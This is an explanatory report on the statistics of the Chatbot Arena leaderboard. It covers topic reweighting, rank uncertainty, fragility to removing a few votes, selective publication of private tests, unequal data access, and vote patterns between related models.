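None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30.

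Chance lowers all of these correlations. An average group has about 1,900 votes with a winner, or roughly 70 per model, so a model's win rate within a group has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Ranking the models on random groups of prompts of the same size would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Chance can't explain MiniMax-M1's win rate in mathematics, which is more than eight standard errors from its win rate on other topics.

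Votes are also an imperfect measure of correctness. Jung and colleagues had two AI graders check the answers to mathematics prompts with definite solutions, and kept the 2,143 prompts on which the graders agreed. When only one answer was right, visitors voted for it 74% of the time. When both were right, visitors still picked a winner in 56% of cases, presumably because of the explanation or the layout.

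### Reweighting the prompts

A buyer whose work has a different mix of topics can reweight the votes. The first step is to estimate each model's result separately for each group of prompts. The second is to average those results using the group's share of the buyer's own work:

reweighted result = sum over groups of (share of the stated use × result in that group).

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes on programming prompts and 45% of votes on everything else. If 30% of the votes are on programming, A wins 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 45 = 49.5% overall and narrowly loses. For a software company whose prompts are 80% programming, A wins 57%, so the ranking depends on the mix of prompts, as in the earlier example of coding and writing.

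Jung and colleagues built an interactive tool that does this and watched ten practitioners use it to choose models. One participant ignored a Kimi model's 100% win rate because it was based on few votes, and another added related topics to get a larger sample. Adding topics reduces the noise, but the added prompts may be less like the participant's own work.

Reweighting increases uncertainty because it relies heavily on groups with few votes. If A and B met in 1,000 votes, the standard error of A's overall win rate is 1.6 points. With 300 programming votes, the software company's reweighted figure has a standard error of 2.3 points. If only 20 of the 1,000 votes concern law, a law firm that gives legal prompts 80% of the weight gets a standard error of about 9 points, roughly what it would get from 31 votes on its own mix of prompts.

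The uncertainty is large in real data too. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, analysed ten models from the same release of votes. Arena tags each prompt with any of ten labels, such as code, creativity or problem solving, and the study lets each label raise or lower each model's strength:

strength on a prompt = baseline + sum of the effects of the prompt's labels.

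The researchers then computed intervals for the differences between models and converted them into intervals for ranks. If two of the other nine models are clearly better than model A and three are clearly worse, A's rank is between 3 and 7.

For prompts labelled only as problem solving, eight of the ten models had intervals that included first place. Some differences were clear, however. The table gives estimated ranks with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns are for prompts with several labels.

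| Model | Code only | Creativity only | Complex coding | Creative task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 2 (1–3) | 9 (4–10) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 10 (10) | 1 (1) |

Qwen-Max is clearly ahead of Grok-4 on complex coding and clearly behind it on creative tasks, so which model ranks higher for a buyer depends on the buyer's mix of work. The exact ranks are less certain. Grok-4 is fifth on code alone but last on complex coding, a category that combines six labels. The method assumes that the labels' effects can simply be added, and it treats the turns of one conversation as independent votes, which probably makes the intervals too narrow.

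Avelar Menendez and colleagues estimated how the strengths of five models varied with prompt length, using an older set of about 55,000 votes. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), one version of GPT-4 was clearly first, another was second and Vicuna-7B was last. Above 1,127 tokens, any of the five could have held any rank. The models may still differ on long prompts, but these votes aren't enough to determine how.

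Reweighting also can't make up for a missing group. In 2025, Arena accepted no prompts longer than 12,000 characters, so no weighting of its votes could show which model was better at summarising a contract longer than that.

Giving legal prompts more weight changes the mix of topics but not who judged the answers, so it doesn't help when voters lack the relevant expertise. A hobbyist may vote for a confident answer that a lawyer would reject, much as crowdworkers and experts disagreed in the relabelling studies. Political questions may have no right answer. In the audit by Jung and colleagues, Moonshot's Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower on political and historical disputes than overall. It took sides more often than any other model, but voters showed no clear preference in the 81 votes with a winner that compared an answer taking sides with a balanced one.

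### Removing two votes out of 57,477

Groups of prompts affect a ranking through thousands of votes, but a few individual votes can also change it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Among 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview into first place.

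Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. The contribution is roughly

leverage × (actual result − predicted chance of winning).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The leverage depends on which models met and how many votes they have. If a model has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a win contributes 0.05 times the leverage and a loss contributes −0.95 times the leverage, so one upset counts as much as 19 expected wins. The program sorts the votes by contribution, removes the most influential ones and fits the Bradley-Terry model again to check that the order changes. It starts with the closest pairs of models and takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. Because the search is approximate, a smaller set of votes may also be enough to change the order.

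The two votes were upsets of this kind. GPT-4-1106-preview lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which judged that neither vote matched what a typical user would prefer.

| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
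| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

This fragility is not in itself evidence of bias. If A beats B by 501 votes to 499, removing three of A's wins puts B ahead, even if every vote was honest and the prompts were a perfect sample. The fragility mainly shows that the two models are close. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games can also change which team ranks first, and nobody would conclude from this that the results were biased. A ranking can also be biased but stable. If voters' taste for long answers gives A a lead of 600 to 400, removing a handful of votes will not change the order.

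The test also looks for the worst possible removal, which would hardly ever happen by chance. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575 of them, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. Error bars account for this random variation but don't replace the test. Under a ranking rule that treats models with overlapping error bars as tied, removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

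Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Larger gaps between its six models could also explain this. The method is most useful for finding votes to inspect. Decisive votes that all came from one account, or all concerned one repeated prompt, would be a reason to suspect manipulation or bias.

### Testing in private and publishing the best

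Developers can influence which of their models a live leaderboard ranks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena votes and records of 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. They found that Arena let developers test unreleased models anonymously and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 such models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

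Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's strength, because the highest score is probably due in part to luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the error bars overlap, so the scores don't differ meaningfully. That is correct, but each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so a developer who always published the higher of two such scores would still gain about 6 points on average from luck alone.

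The size of the gain is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 models in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated models differ in quality, which the researchers chose. In the operators' own simulation, the gain from luck was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 equally good models will on average be 2.2 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

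An 11-point lead means a 51.6% chance of winning instead of 50%. That is too little to make a weak model look strong, but enough to move it past a close rival. The operators say the error fades as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten models at once, they promised to mark its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. If the 3,000 test votes continue to count, about 7 of the 11 points would remain after those 2,000 votes.

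Developers normally test models that differ, so the best score also reflects a real difference. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, with nine other models between them. The operators consider this a proper use of the leaderboard because it helps developers find their best model. They are right if the ranking is used only to claim that Arena's visitors prefer a model. If it is used to support a broader claim, private testing can create a differential bias, because a developer who tests 27 versions can choose the one that best suits these visitors, while a rival who tests only one has no such choice.

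Meta, for example, entered a version of Llama 4 that was customised to please human voters and differed from the one the public could download. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the public version and changed their policy. Willison also complained that the operators' first replies to *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not address the selective publication of scores.

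### Unequal access to the prompts

Every vote gives the developers of the two models a real visitor's prompt, at least when Arena reaches the models through the developers' own servers. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On the busiest days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%.

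The operators replied that they show the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. They also put the share of open models at 40.9%. The figure from Singh and colleagues is close to this, at 38.6%, once it includes the 8.9% they counted separately for fully open-source models.

Old prompts are useful because visitors often submit the same ones again. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one seven-billion-parameter base model on three mixtures of training data. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B.

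| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. The operators object that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about votes on Arena itself. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can bring a large gain on similar prompts without improving general knowledge, but not how much any developer gained on the live leaderboard. The AI judge may also have rewarded a chatty style that the model learned from the Arena data, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, would not measure real improvements in conversation.

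Retiring models can also distort the ranking, because the mix of prompts changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left before this change keeps a score based mostly on English prompts, while newer models are scored on a more varied mix. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the order of the other three models changed when one was retired before the mix shifted. They chose the win rates to illustrate the problem, so the simulation doesn't show how many real rankings are affected.

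### Votes between similar models

Even with a constant mix of prompts, a single strength score per model may not describe the votes well. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two models' results against shared opponents determine how they will do against each other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Excluding ties, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its direct votes against Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%.

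To measure the difference, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (a − b).

For unrelated models, k is 1. For versions of the same model, it was 1.37 (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), compared with 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% chance to 76%. One explanation is that similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters tend to agree on which is better, while choosing between very different answers depends more on taste. Related models also tie more often: 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models.

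Prompt topics could have produced this pattern, for instance if visitors happened to compare related models on prompts that separate them sharply. Bakshi and colleagues therefore sorted the prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a separate strength for each topic. In the 2025 votes that Jung and colleagues also used, the multipliers rose instead of shrinking, from 1.24 to 1.46 for versions, from 1.15 to 1.20 for sizes and from 1.17 to 1.24 for other models from one developer. The 20 topics are broad, so differences between prompts within a topic could still contribute to the pattern. These newer votes also provide weaker evidence because there are far fewer of them.

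The effect hardly changes the leaderboard. About 89% of the votes compare unrelated models, and after the correction no model in the larger dataset moved more than three places. No two related models swapped order. The error matters to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. Direct votes between the two versions measure this better than the scores do, and the researchers estimate that about 260 such votes give the win rate to within 3 points.

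### What the votes leave open

Bakshi and colleagues could not tell whether voters agree more about similar answers or whether different voters care about different things that related models share. Arena's votes rarely distinguish between such explanations, because the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. This makes voters' tastes hard to separate from the topics they ask about, as in some of the relabelling studies. If programmers ask mostly about code and also like terse answers, the votes can't show whether a terse model writes better code or is judged by people who prefer its style. An experiment could separate the two by having programmers and other people judge the same answers.

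The visitors are also self-selected, and their identities are mostly unknown. The large share of programming prompts suggests that many are developers. Petrova and colleagues recorded their participants' ages, but without such information about Arena's voters, nobody can reweight them to resemble a wider public or check whether a few enthusiasts cast many of the votes.

There is also no agreed target population to compare the leaderboard's prompts with. A 30% share for programming may be too high if every AI user counts equally, and too low if users are weighted by how much they spend. A survey of what people use AI for could supply the shares for one of these definitions, but someone would still have to choose which definition to use.
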